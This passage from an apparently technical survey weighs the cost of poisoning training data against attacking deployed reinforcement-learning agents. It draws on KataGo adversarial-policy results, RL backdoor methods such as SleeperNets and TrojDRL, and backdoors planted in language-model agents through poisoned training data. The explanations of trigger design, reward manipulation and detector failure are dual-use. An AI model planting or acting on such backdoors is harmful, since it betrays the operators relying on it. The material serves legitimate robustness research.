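The six attacked steps in Pong were 9% of the total, which implies a stretch of about 67 steps, or roughly one rally, not a whole game. Two attacked steps make the paddle miss one ball. A game of Pong goes to 21 points, so at that rate a complete defeat would take about 42 attacked steps. In TORCS, a single attacked step can be enough for a whole episode, because a crash ends it. The lowest counts come from tasks where one mistake is irreversible, whereas every mistake in the two-state problem can be reversed.

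The counts also leave out preparation. Sun and colleagues trained the prediction model on about 20 million frames sampled from the victim's training, and the antagonists for the control tasks on 8 million frames. They also used a perturbation method that reliably induces the attacker's chosen action.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, assume that last ability, so their count of induced mistakes measures how fragile the task and policy are, regardless of the quality of the false images. Their agents balance a pole on a cart and earn 1 point per step for up to 500 steps. On average, between 7 and 9 induced mistakes lowered the agents' scores by about 490 points. Those mistakes equal under 2% of the steps in an undisturbed episode, but the pole fell after 9 to 12 steps, so the attacker interfered at roughly three quarters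 of the steps actually taken. When the attacker was limited to five mistakes, the loss depended heavily on how the agent had learned, ranging from 224 points for the most resistant policy to 462 for a deep Q-network.

Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack tries to lead the agent to a chosen state, much as targeted poisoning aims for a particular outcome. It uses a video prediction model to plan a sequence of actions, alters the current frame so that the agent takes the first one, and then plans again from the agent's new state. In three of the five games, it reached states up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It did worse in the other two, which had many randomly appearing enemies that the video model predicted poorly. Because the attacker has to alter every frame along the way, steering the agent requires altering a much larger share of frames than waiting for a moment when one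 mistake is fatal.

Newer agents often have a memory, so one false image can affect their decisions after the attacker has stopped. A world-model agent, for example, keeps a running internal summary of what it has observed and uses it to predict future outcomes. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four such agents on 20 robotic and control tasks, altering every frame, half of the episode, or occasional frames. Early or frequent alterations did the most harm. Attacks on the agent's internal summary or its estimates of value could be as damaging as attacks aimed directly at its actions. Compressing, smoothing or adding noise to the images helped little once the attacker took those defences into account.

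### Preparing an attack without the weights

An outsider usually can't compute gradients through the victim's network, so Qu and colleagues search with a genetic algorithm. They submit candidate images, observe the policy's action probabilities, and keep the images that bring another action's probability closest to exceeding that of the original action. To save effort, they attack only frames where the probabilities show little uncertainty. In Breakout, altering about 1% of frames was enough to defeat a deep Q-network. But this search requires the attacker to query the victim repeatedly for each frame while the game is running.

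*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) moves all the queries to the preparation stage, when the attacker trains a network to generate the perturbations used in the attack. Training relies on a second network that estimates how much reward the victim will collect when it receives the altered images. Both networks learn from the victim's observable behaviour. To reduce the number of real interactions, the attacker also trains a world model and uses it to generate four imagined steps for each real one.

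The attack changed no pixel by more than 8/255 and reduced the victim's reward on the image-based task Cheetah Run to 1.6, compared with 151 under a standard gradient attack that, unlike this one, used the victim's weights. It makes no queries at each step, but the attacker still has to intercept and alter every frame. Preparation took 20 rounds of training, each with 5,000 updates to the reward estimator and 5,000 to the generator.

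Attackers also have to find training settings that work. Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier papers had typically used 30 to 200. Some choose a false observation directly, while others choose a target action and then use a gradient step to find an observation that produces it. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defence were rarely among the best against another, so an attacker can't count on reusing them.

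Testing six training methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, or about 1,380 for each method. These figures are for a thorough search, and a real attacker could probably use much less compute. When Andam and colleagues randomly sampled between 7 and 56 settings for one type of attack, the results approached the strongest attack from the full search as the sample grew, but never beat it.

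### Policies trained to resist

The defender can raise these costs by training the policy to perform well under the worst permitted perturbation. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared such policies with ordinary ones under six attacks on simulated robots. The table gives the average return without an attack and under the most damaging of the six.

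| Task | Ordinary policy, no attack | Ordinary policy, worst attack | Robust policy, no attack | Robust policy, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Robust training prevented the worst collapses but reduced the normal return by 32% to 72%, so it raises the average return only if attacks are common. The robust policy has the higher average return on Ant once the worst attack hits more than about 44% of episodes, and on HalfCheetah once it hits more than about 74%. An operator for whom a single failure is a disaster might prefer the robust policy even if attacks were rarer.

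The loss of performance doesn't seem inevitable. In theory, if the permitted false observations never change which action is truly best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training, in which a very strong adversary creates many mediocre policies that are hard to improve by small steps. They got better results by adjusting the adversary's strength.

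Advis, Andam and colleagues' own training method, also narrows the gap. It reuses ordinary training data to estimate how the policy would perform under attack. On HalfCheetah, an Advis policy had a return of 4,781 without an attack and 4,111 against the strongest of the 2,328 attackers. WocaR-RL, a rival method designed for worst-case performance, had returns of 5,666 and −89. Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three main tasks, but on Walker2d a simpler method had a higher average return when the average included more than the strongest 2% of attackers.

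Every figure of this kind is an upper limit on the true worst case, because an untried attack may be stronger. This applies to Li and colleagues' six attacks and, to a lesser extent, to the 2,328.

### Opponents that exploit a policy

An attacker who plays against the victim, as in the simulated robot contests, looks for legal moves that lead to situations where the victim's policy makes a serious mistake.

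In the best-known case, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. During a game, their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It needed more access during training, when it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and ran KataGo's network on positions of its choice, though it did not use the network's weights.

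The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without examining possible continuations before choosing a move. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A simple rule against passing too early stopped the attack completely.

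Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule in place. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls only a move before the capture. Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to beat the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72%.

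The adversary loses to amateur Go players, so it beats the victim by exploiting a specific weakness. This makes the comparison of training compute more meaningful, because anyone who used as much compute as the victim's developers could expect to train an equally strong player and win half the games without exploiting a weakness.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. He needed no access to the bot beyond playing it, although he relied on the earlier research to know what to do. The trained adversary transferred less well to other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training.

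KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

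Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence as it developed, along with two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training the victim for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, to find out whether the network's design was to blame. The table shows the adversary's total training computation as a share of the victim's. (Tseng and colleagues put the original attack at 10%, where Wang and colleagues had estimated 14%.)

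| Victim | Adversary's computation | Positions the victim examines per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, final adversary | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, new adversary | 5% | 512 | 81% |
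| Vision transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences prevented attacks, but they made attacking harder. The new adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the victim examined 4,096 positions per move. The vision transformer's 467% is misleading because that victim had trained for only 563 GPU-days and the figure includes the compute used to train the original adversary, which Tseng and colleagues adapted with about 409 more GPU-days.

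An attacker who already has a working adversary can use far less compute than these totals. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo needed about 293 GPU-days of training beyond its predecessor, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the victim. It also found a new variation on the same ring. A different adversary beat the December 2023 version with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This trick worked less well as KataGo searched more.

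Training against a varied population of opponents also gives only limited protection. In the two-player experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained this way were generally harder to exploit than a policy trained alone. But for every finished policy, an opponent trained against it eventually won more than half of their games.

Finding a new attack takes more computation than defending against a known one. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the victim to resist them. A more efficient search would help both attackers and defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which looks for game situations that a policy handles badly and does not need to train an opponent. An attacker would still have to bring those situations about. For language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) automates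 the search with a trained attacker, whose methods include prompt injection, and uses the attacks it finds to make later models more robust.

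## Is poisoning cheaper? The argument premise by premise

The argument that poisoning is cheaper than evasion has five premises: poisoning has a lasting effect, training data are easy to reach, the cost of poisoning grows slowly, poisoning can produce behaviour that false observations can't, and it is hard to notice. Each premise holds for only some systems. Even where all five hold, whether poisoning is cheaper depends on how often the attacker wants the policy to fail.

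### The break-even condition

Suppose poisoning has a one-time cost P, while evasion costs c in every attacked episode. If the attacker wants N episodes to go wrong before the operator retrains the policy on clean data, poisoning is cheaper when

$$P < cN$$

P and c usually come in different units, such as changed rewards and overridden actions, so the comparison needs a conversion rate, k. This is the number of run-time interventions that would cost the attacker as much as one unit of change to the training data. Evasion may also need preparation, which costs S in run-time units. The condition then becomes

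$$kP < S + cN$$

The value of k depends on the attacker. It is close to zero for an employee with access to the robot's training database and very large for a passer-by with a sticker.

In the two-state problem, the attacker wants the agent to move at every step. False observations can't achieve this, so a run-time attack has to override every action, which takes 100 interventions in a 100-step episode. The swap produces the same behaviour by changing each stored reward by 1. Both attacks do equal harm, reducing the agent's reward by 1 per step. Ignoring preparation costs, the swap is cheaper once N exceeds kP/100.

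| Copies of each record | Total change (P) | Break-even episodes if k = 1 | Break-even episodes if k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 400 | 400,000 |

With the small file and k = 1, poisoning breaks even with attacking the deployed policy after four steps, but with the large file and k = 1,000, it breaks even only if the policy runs for 400,000 episodes without clean retraining.

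An attacker may want a car to crash only once. In the racing simulator TORCS, Sun and colleagues needed to alter only one step, so c and N are both 1. Without preparation costs, poisoning is cheaper only if kP is below 1, that is, if the whole change to the training data costs less than altering one observation. Preparation could still make poisoning cheaper, since Sun and colleagues trained their prediction model on about 20 million frames. If that work cost the attacker as much as altering 1,000 observations, the limit on kP would rise from 1 to 1,001.

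Another drawback of ordinary poisoning is that a policy taught to crash will probably crash in the developer's tests too, and so never be deployed. The attacker needs to plant a backdoor, so that the policy drives well until a moment the attacker chooses.

### How long the effect lasts

The attacker has to poison the training data only once because poisoning changes the policy itself, but the operator can remove this advantage by retraining. If the operator retrains from scratch on clean data every 100 episodes, an attacker who wants to spoil 1,000 episodes has to poison the data ten times, which brings the total to 10P.

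Frequent retraining doesn't always make N small. The news site updates its policy every night, but a policy poisoned for one day might still serve a million visitors.

A learner may also recover without a clean restart. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked deep Q-networks that had nearly finished learning the Atari games Breakout and Pong. They altered each training frame with a fixed probability and limited each perturbation to 0.004. At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, scores fell and then recovered, even though the attack continued. At 0.8 and 1, the agents did not recover during the experiment.

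Behzadan and Munir suggest that the replay buffer must contain enough altered frames before the agent can learn to cope with them. The recovered agents played almost as well as the originals on unaltered frames. They also withstood test-time attacks better than agents trained without interference, so a failed poisoning attempt can make later attacks of this kind harder.

Backdoors can survive further training because clean data never contain the trigger. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a language model learned a backdoor from training data that was 5% poisoned. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on 200 clean customer-service tasks and rewarded for completing each one. This reward did not penalise the backdoor, because the trigger was absent and the planted behaviour could occur without stopping the model from completing the task.

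A low P may come with a low N, because how long a backdoor lasts can depend on how much the attacker spent on it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports one training run at each of several contamination rates for a language model with four billion parameters. With 0.1% of the initial training text poisoned, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 22.5% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, and on 20.0% after further preference training and reinforcement learning. At rates of 0.01% and below, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all three stages.

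### Access to the data and to the running system

The premise that data are easier to reach amounts to the claim that k is small. It is most convincing when a system learns from public feedback. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the chatbot Tay, which Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. These users needed no access to a database, but they reached the training data by talking to the deployed system, so the data were no easier to reach than the system.

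Research on backdoors often assumes much more access. The attacker in *SleeperNets* has broken into the machine on which the agent trains and can see every observation, action and reward. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) considers two attackers. One is a company that trains agents for clients and can change observations, actions and rewards. The other has tampered with the training environment and can change only observations and rewards. The attacker in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) also tampers with the environment, through the simulator in which the agent learns.

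A low contamination rate is only weak evidence that such attacks take little effort overall. Someone who controls the training machine might be able to replace the finished policy file without poisoning anything. Poisoning would then be attractive because it is easier to hide, and most of the effort would go into gaining access to the machine.

Some systems accept input from anyone once deployed but keep their logs private, and Grosse and colleagues' survey suggests that this is more common than the reverse. In healthcare, according to *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, developers often publish their models so that others can check them before deployment. An outsider can then use the model's weights for a gradient attack. The published model also helps a poisoner plan, but it doesn't let them edit a hospital's records.

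However, an attacker who can only change what is in front of an agent's sensors cannot always carry out an evasion attack. *SleeperNets* argues that many false observations require such precise changes that the attacker needs direct access to the sensors. For example, setting thousands of a camera's pixels to exact values is much harder than putting a sticker in front of it.

The same access may also allow an attacker both to poison training and to attack the deployed policy. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of an interactive billboard in the background of driving footage, tags on items in a recommender system, and orders placed far from the current price in a financial market. An attacker could control these inputs during and after training. In that case, k no longer includes a difference in access, only differences in effort and in the risk of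 detection.

### How fast the cost grows

Poisoning costs grow slowly with the length of training, whereas evasion costs grow with the length of deployment. In the earlier example, poisoning a live learner with the penalty for staying costs 2,000 over a million training steps. If training then stops, P stays at 2,000 and its growth rate no longer matters. An evasion attack that makes 100 overrides per episode reaches the same cost after 20 × k episodes, or 20,000 episodes if k is 1,000.

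Slow growth in the poisoning cost matters more if the agent never stops learning. Overriding a finished policy for a million steps would take a million interventions, so poisoning a live learner for as long is cheaper if k is below 500. Over 100 million steps, the poisoning cost rises only to 20,000, so the limit on k rises to 5,000. Poisoning can therefore be cheaper even when rewards are very hard to change, if the system runs for long enough.

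This advantage disappears if the learner keeps exploring at a constant rate. With 10% random exploration, the penalty stays at 0.1 per step and k must stay below 10, however long the system runs. Rangi and colleagues showed that slow growth may also be impossible when rewards must stay within a fixed range.

In deep learning, an attacker can save effort by stopping once the attack works. In the *SleeperNets* experiments, the attacker skipped poisoning whenever the backdoor was already succeeding every time, which reduced the share of poisoned observations to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in a bitcoin-trading task. But these percentages don't measure the size of the changes, and the main limitation *SleeperNets* reports is that its reward changes can become arbitrarily large.

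The cost per attacked episode can fall for evasion too. Schott and colleagues distinguish attacks that solve a new optimization problem for every observation from attacks that train an adversarial policy once and reuse it. Training raises the setup cost S but lowers the per-episode cost c. In the Go attack, a person eventually learned the winning method and could use it without a computer. Treating poisoning as a one-time cost and evasion as purely a running cost would overlook this reuse.

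### Behaviour that false observations can't produce

The premise that poisoning can achieve more is true in the two-state problem, where the clean policy never moves, whatever false observation it receives. Lu and colleagues tested something similar with neural networks. Their attacker appends a message of a few numbers to the agent's observation. The message depends only on the current state, and the attacker can't hide the true observation or change the rewards or the environment.

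These messages have no effect on a learner that keeps a separate table entry for every input and starts with the same values for every message. In a neural network, learning about one input also changes the output for others, which gives the attacker some influence.

In the Reacher task, a simulated robot arm learns to reach for a target, and the attacker wants it to reach for a different point after training. Lu and colleagues compared agents that received random messages during training with agents that received messages designed for the attack. They then trained a test-time attacker directly against each finished policy. Even this attacker could not achieve the best possible result against agents that received random messages, whereas an attacker that had never trained against the particular agent came close to it when that agent had received the designed messages.

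An experiment with a simulated pendulum suggests why. Varying the message produced a much wider range of actions in agents trained with the designed messages, so poisoning had given a test-time attacker more actions to induce. The response was similar across ten separately trained agents.

The preparation required modest computing power but a good simulator. For the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, Lu and colleagues trained 8,388,608 practice agents in two hours on four V100 GPUs. Reacher took 20 hours on four GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours.

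None of this makes poisoning cheaper for goals an attacker can also reach through evasion. An attacker who wants a program to lose a game or a car to crash may be able to exploit mistakes the clean policy already makes. If feeding the policy false observations fails, overriding its actions may still work. Poisoning also has limits. For example, it can't teach the learner with the dial to prefer the middle setting.

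### The chance of getting caught

A run-time attacker risks detection in every attacked episode. If the risk is 1% per episode, the attacker has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes unnoticed and less than a 1% chance of completing 500. Someone who edits a file risks breaking in only once. This favours poisoning when N is large but matters little for a single crash.

The altered records, however, can still be inspected after the attack. An operator with a clean copy can compare the files months later, and investigators can examine the data after an accident. False observations leave no such evidence unless the system stores them. Ma and colleagues suggest that changing only a few records makes an attack harder to detect, but the single altered reward in their one-goal grid was easy to spot.

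The poisoned policy's poor performance can also expose the attack. In the two-state problem, the policy earns 0 instead of 10, which even a short test in the real environment would reveal. Operators in medicine or finance often can't run such a test, so they estimate the new policy's value from logged data. An attacker may be able to corrupt this estimate too.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, altering 3% to 5% of the recorded states changed the estimated value of the best policy by more than 340% on HIV treatment data and more than 100% on the MountainCar control task. The attacker in these experiments knew the data and the estimation method. Such an attacker could make a bad policy look good enough to deploy, or have a good one rejected.

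### Backdoors in online reinforcement learning

An attacker must first plant a backdoor and then show the trigger, and both steps take effort. Kiourti and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on six Atari games with an actor-critic learner, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good each situation is. Their trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of the most recent frame. When the patch appeared during training, the agent received a reward of 1 for the target action and −1 for any other.

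After Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training frames (0.025%), the agents chose the target action at least 99% of the time when the patch was present. They also planted an untargeted backdoor, which makes the agent act at random. Untargeted backdoors and smaller patches required more poisoned frames.

To measure how long the patch must be shown at run time, the researchers picked a random moment in Breakout and showed the patch in every frame from then until the agent lost a life.

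| Agent | Average frames until a lost life, with patch | Average frames until a lost life, without patch |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted backdoor, actions overridden in training | 24 | 660 |
| Targeted backdoor, actions not overridden | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted backdoor | 20 | 741 |
| Clean agent | 723 | 613 |

About 20 frames pass between hits, so the agent typically missed the next ball. The patch did not harm the clean agent. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 371 frames for the clean agent shown the patch.

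At run time, this backdoor needs about 24 altered frames per lost life, while the well-timed evasion attack by Sun and colleagues needed two altered steps to make an agent miss the ball in Breakout. However, showing a fixed patch is simpler than computing a perturbation for a particular frame. If computing one perturbation takes as much effort as showing 20 patches, evasion takes the equivalent of 40 patches per lost life, 16 more than the backdoor. If poisoning a training frame takes as much effort as showing a patch, and evasion needs no preparation, the attacker would then recover the effort of poisoning 20,000 frames after 1,250 lost lives. If a perturbation takes no more effort than 12 patches, the attacker never recovers the effort of poisoning.

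These figures come from different agents, so they only illustrate the calculation. An attacker who waited for the ball to approach would also need fewer patches than one who started at a random moment. *CS-GBA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in offline datasets, tests both occasional triggers and continuous bursts.

Atari turned out to be an easy case in later experiments. *SleeperNets* shows that fixed rewards, such as 1 for the target action and −1 for others, can fail because they don't account for the value of the next state. Suppose that, when the trigger appears, the target action leads to a state worth 5 and the alternative leads to one worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the alternative is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the agent chooses the alternative despite the trigger.

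The attack in *SleeperNets* subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the poisoned reward. The rewards become 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 for the target action and 0 − 9 = −9 for the alternative. Adding the discounted next-state values back gives the actions total values of 1 and 0, so the target action has the higher value whatever state follows. The attacker also adjusts the reward just before the trigger, so that the values of ordinary states don't change and the agent still learns its normal task. The attacker waits until the episode ends in order to estimate these future values.

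The paper compared this method with weaker versions of two earlier attacks, TrojDRL and BadRL. This version of TrojDRL could not override actions. BadRL, which poisons only states where the target action would do the most harm, used a hand-made trigger instead of an optimized one. The table shows how often the trigger produced the target action.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL without overrides | BadRL with hand-made trigger |
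|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |

BadRL failed on Highway Merge because the task had too few critical states to give the learner the repeated examples it needed. An evasion attacker, by contrast, can intervene less often by waiting for a rare critical moment, because one mistake may be enough. The SleeperNets attack also needed a minimum amount of poisoning on Highway Merge. In a test with simplified reward changes, it succeeded 1.1% of the time when the attacker could poison 0.1% of observations, and 95.1% of the time at 0.25%.

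Critical states, where the choice of action matters most, can still be useful targets. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* also places triggers in these states and reports better results than earlier backdoor attacks in its robot experiments.

Researchers disagree about whether the attacker should also override actions during training. *TooBadRL* (2025) does so at regular intervals so that the agent experiences the target action together with the trigger. *SleeperNets* argues that overrides are unnecessary and make the attack easier to detect.

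The Daze attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* leaves the rewards unchanged. When the agent fails to take the target action, Daze puts it into a "dazed" state for some training steps. The attack disturbs more steps than its predecessors if dazed steps are counted, but these generally become rarer as the agent learns to obey the trigger.

Defenders have some chance of finding a backdoor, but it can be difficult. Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering, which looks for inputs that produce the same action through different activations in the network. It failed, partly because so few frames were poisoned and partly because the agent also chose the target action for more than one reason unrelated to the backdoor. Even when 10% of the samples were poisoned, the method separated them only if the defender knew how many groups to look for.

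Another method, Neural Cleanse, needs no training data and searches for a small pattern that pushes the network towards one output. It recovered a pattern close to the original patch for the targeted backdoor but failed on the untargeted one. A targeted backdoor can therefore be detected in the finished network even after the poisoned data are gone.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to measure the effort required for poisoning and evasion on the same task in the same unit. Xu and colleagues contrast the two kinds of attack in their review of earlier work, but their experiments cover only reward poisoning.

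Behzadan and Munir come close to comparing the two costs directly. They attacked the same games during and after training, with the same method and the same limit on each perturbation, so the attacks could be compared by the number of frames altered. But they report the agents' scores, not how many frames each attack must alter to do a given amount of damage. Suppose ruining a policy took a million training frames, with 80% of them altered, and an equally damaging test-time attack altered all 1,000 frames of a game. Poisoning would break even after 800 games if altering a frame cost the same in both settings. If the test-time attacker could do the same damage by altering a quarter of the frames, as Lin and colleagues did on average, poisoning would break even after 3,200 games.

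Lu and colleagues also use one channel for both stages, and their Reacher experiment shows what manipulation during training adds. However, they assign no cost to messages, so the experiment measures how much control the attacker gains but not the cost of gaining it.

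## Why learning from logged data is more exposed

An attacker who can alter only a tiny share of a log may still control most of its records of one rare action. An offline learner can't gather more data on that action, so it has to judge the action from those records. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021), which defined the contamination rate for logged data, centers on this weakness.

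### The least-sampled action

Suppose a log has a million records and the contamination rate ε is 0.01%, so the attacker may replace 100 of them. Replacing 100 records spread over the whole log would barely affect any average. If the attacker concentrates the changes on one state-action pair, the corrupted share of that pair's records is ε divided by the pair's frequency in the log. The table assumes that rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

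| Pair's frequency in the log | Records of the pair | Share the attacker can corrupt | Largest possible shift in its average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 0.02% | 200 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100% | 1 |

To make a bad action look as good as the best one, the attacker has to raise its average reward by the gap between them. In a one-step problem with rewards of 0 or 1, this takes

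$$\text{changes}=N\times\text{frequency}\times\text{gap}$$

where N is the number of records. Suppose the best action pays 0.5 on average. An action that pays 0.49 and makes up 10% of the log needs 1,000 changes to draw level. An action that pays only 0.1 but makes up 0.02% of the log needs 80. The attacker can promote the far worse action with less than a tenth of the changes, because so few honest records stand in the way.

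Logs of expert behaviour may well contain few examples of bad actions. Zhang and colleagues point to medicine and driving, where skilled people have already generated plenty of data. Doctors seldom choose a treatment they know to be harmful, so a hospital's log would have few records of how badly it works.

A larger log doesn't help against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the sources. In a log of a billion records with the same proportions, the rarest action in the table would have 100,000 records, and the attacker could replace all of them.

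### A loss that no learner can avoid

Zhang and colleagues turned this argument into a limit on every possible learner. They measure a problem's size by its dimension, d, the number of features in a linear Markov decision process. When the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair, d is the number of pairs. At least one pair then makes up at most 1/d of the log, so an attacker who concentrates on that pair can corrupt a share of about dε of its records.

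The proof compares two environments in which a well-known action has an average reward of dε/2. In the first, a rare action always gives zero reward and the log is clean. In the second, the rare action has an average reward of dε, but the attacker has changed all its rewards of 1 to 0 in the log. The learner sees the same log in both cases, so whichever action it chooses, it loses dε/2 per step in one of the environments. Over an episode of H steps, the unavoidable loss is therefore of order dHε.

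With 100 states and ten actions, d is 1,000, so dε is 0.1 at a contamination rate of 0.01%. In the proof, the agent moves down a branching tree of states and can then repeat one action until the episode ends. Here the tree has four levels, which leaves at least 16 steps of a 20-step episode. A learner that commits to the wrong action loses 0.05 on each of those 16 steps, or 0.8 in total. Splitting the time equally between the two actions would reduce the loss to 0.4, but the learner would lose that much in both environments.

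The attacker can't always make the logs match, because the rare action may by chance have produced too many rewards to erase. Zhang and colleagues show that the attack works at least a quarter of the time. They also show that the limit holds even if the learner plans the data collection in advance, because some pair must receive at most 1/d of the records. Once d reaches 1/ε, or 10,000 pairs in this example, the attacker may control every record of the rarest pair.

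This worst case requires a rare action that could plausibly be the best. The two-state problem has four state-action pairs, so if the log sampled them evenly, an attacker with the same contamination rate could corrupt at most 0.04% of any pair's records.

### Why supervised learning suffers less

In supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from labelled examples, some robust methods have an error under corruption that doesn't grow with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference from reinforcement learning by the number of separate tasks. A reinforcement learner has to estimate d different averages from one mixed log, and the attacker can put all the corruption into whichever average has the fewest records.

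A reinforcement learner is also more exposed because it uses its estimates to choose actions. Suppose the attacker shifts the average reward by 0.1 for a state-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the data. A program that only predicts rewards, tested on similar data, would be wrong by 0.1 in one case out of a thousand, for an average error of 0.0001. A reinforcement learner looks for the action with the highest estimated value. If that is the corrupted action, the agent may choose it at every opportunity and lose reward each time.

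### Corruption the learner hasn't been told about

Designers could try to protect a learner by making it trust rare actions less, but they would need to know how much less. Zhang and colleagues proved that this knowledge is essential when the log doesn't cover every action well. Their proof needs only two actions and no states.

Suppose the log has a million records. The common action appears in 980,000 of them, with an average reward of 0.5. The rare action appears in the other 20,000, with an average recorded reward of 0.75. If the log is clean, the rare action is better. But an attacker with a contamination rate of 1% could have produced the same log from an environment where the rare action's average reward is only 0.25, by changing 10,000 of its rewards from 0 to 1.

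A learner that does well on every clean log must choose the rare action here, because this log may be clean. If the attacker has poisoned the log, the learner loses 0.25 in reward each time it makes that choice. The loss is larger when the action is rarer. With only 10,000 records of the action, the attacker could make it appear to always give a reward of 1 when it always gives 0, and the learner would lose 0.5 per choice.

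If up to 1% of the records may be false, the common action's average can be off by only about 0.01, while the rare action's can be off by 0.5. The learner can use these bounds even though it can't identify the false records. A cautious learner would choose the common action and accept a loss of 0.25 if the log was clean. Without a figure for ε, whoever trains the policy has to guess. Guessing too low leaves the learner open to attack, and guessing too high makes it reject rare actions that are good.

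The proof depends on poor coverage. If each action had 500,000 records, 10,000 changes could shift either average by no more than 0.02, and the learner could do nearly as well without knowing ε.

### Trying the rare action

An online learner can avoid this problem by trying both actions equally often, so that each gets 5,000 of 10,000 trials. An attacker who can corrupt 1% of the trials has 100 changes, enough to raise the previously rare action's average from 0.25 to 0.27, which is still far below 0.5. Because the action is no longer rare, the attacker gains no advantage by concentrating on it. However, 5,000 trials of the worse action forgo 1,250 in reward, and in medicine those trials would be patients given the worse treatment.

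When Zhang and colleagues wrote, the online methods that handled an unknown amount of corruption either needed a suitable exploration policy or tolerated only a shrinking share of corrupted rounds. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) soon improved on this for small environments in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Without being given the total corruption C, their algorithm has regret on the order of √T + C over T episodes. With 10,000 episodes and C = 100, that is about 200, ignoring constants. The older bound of √T + C² gives 10,100, more than the algorithm could lose if every episode failed completely.

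One online method runs several algorithms side by side, each designed for a different amount of corruption, and uses the rewards they earn to decide which to rely on. This doesn't work offline because the learner has no new rewards with which to compare the algorithms.

The guarantee assumes a weaker attacker than some in earlier sections. Wei and colleagues require the attacker to commit to any changes before seeing the agent's action, and C includes changes prepared for actions the agent doesn't take. In the two-state problem, the penalty for staying would therefore count toward C in every round, even when the agent moves and the attacker changes nothing. The guarantee doesn't rule out attacks in which the attacker waits for the agent to depart from the target policy.

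### A view of the whole log

An attacker has time to find the weakest point in a stored log, but doesn't need to see every record. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound still holds if the attacker knows only how often each state-action pair tends to appear and changes only the rewards.

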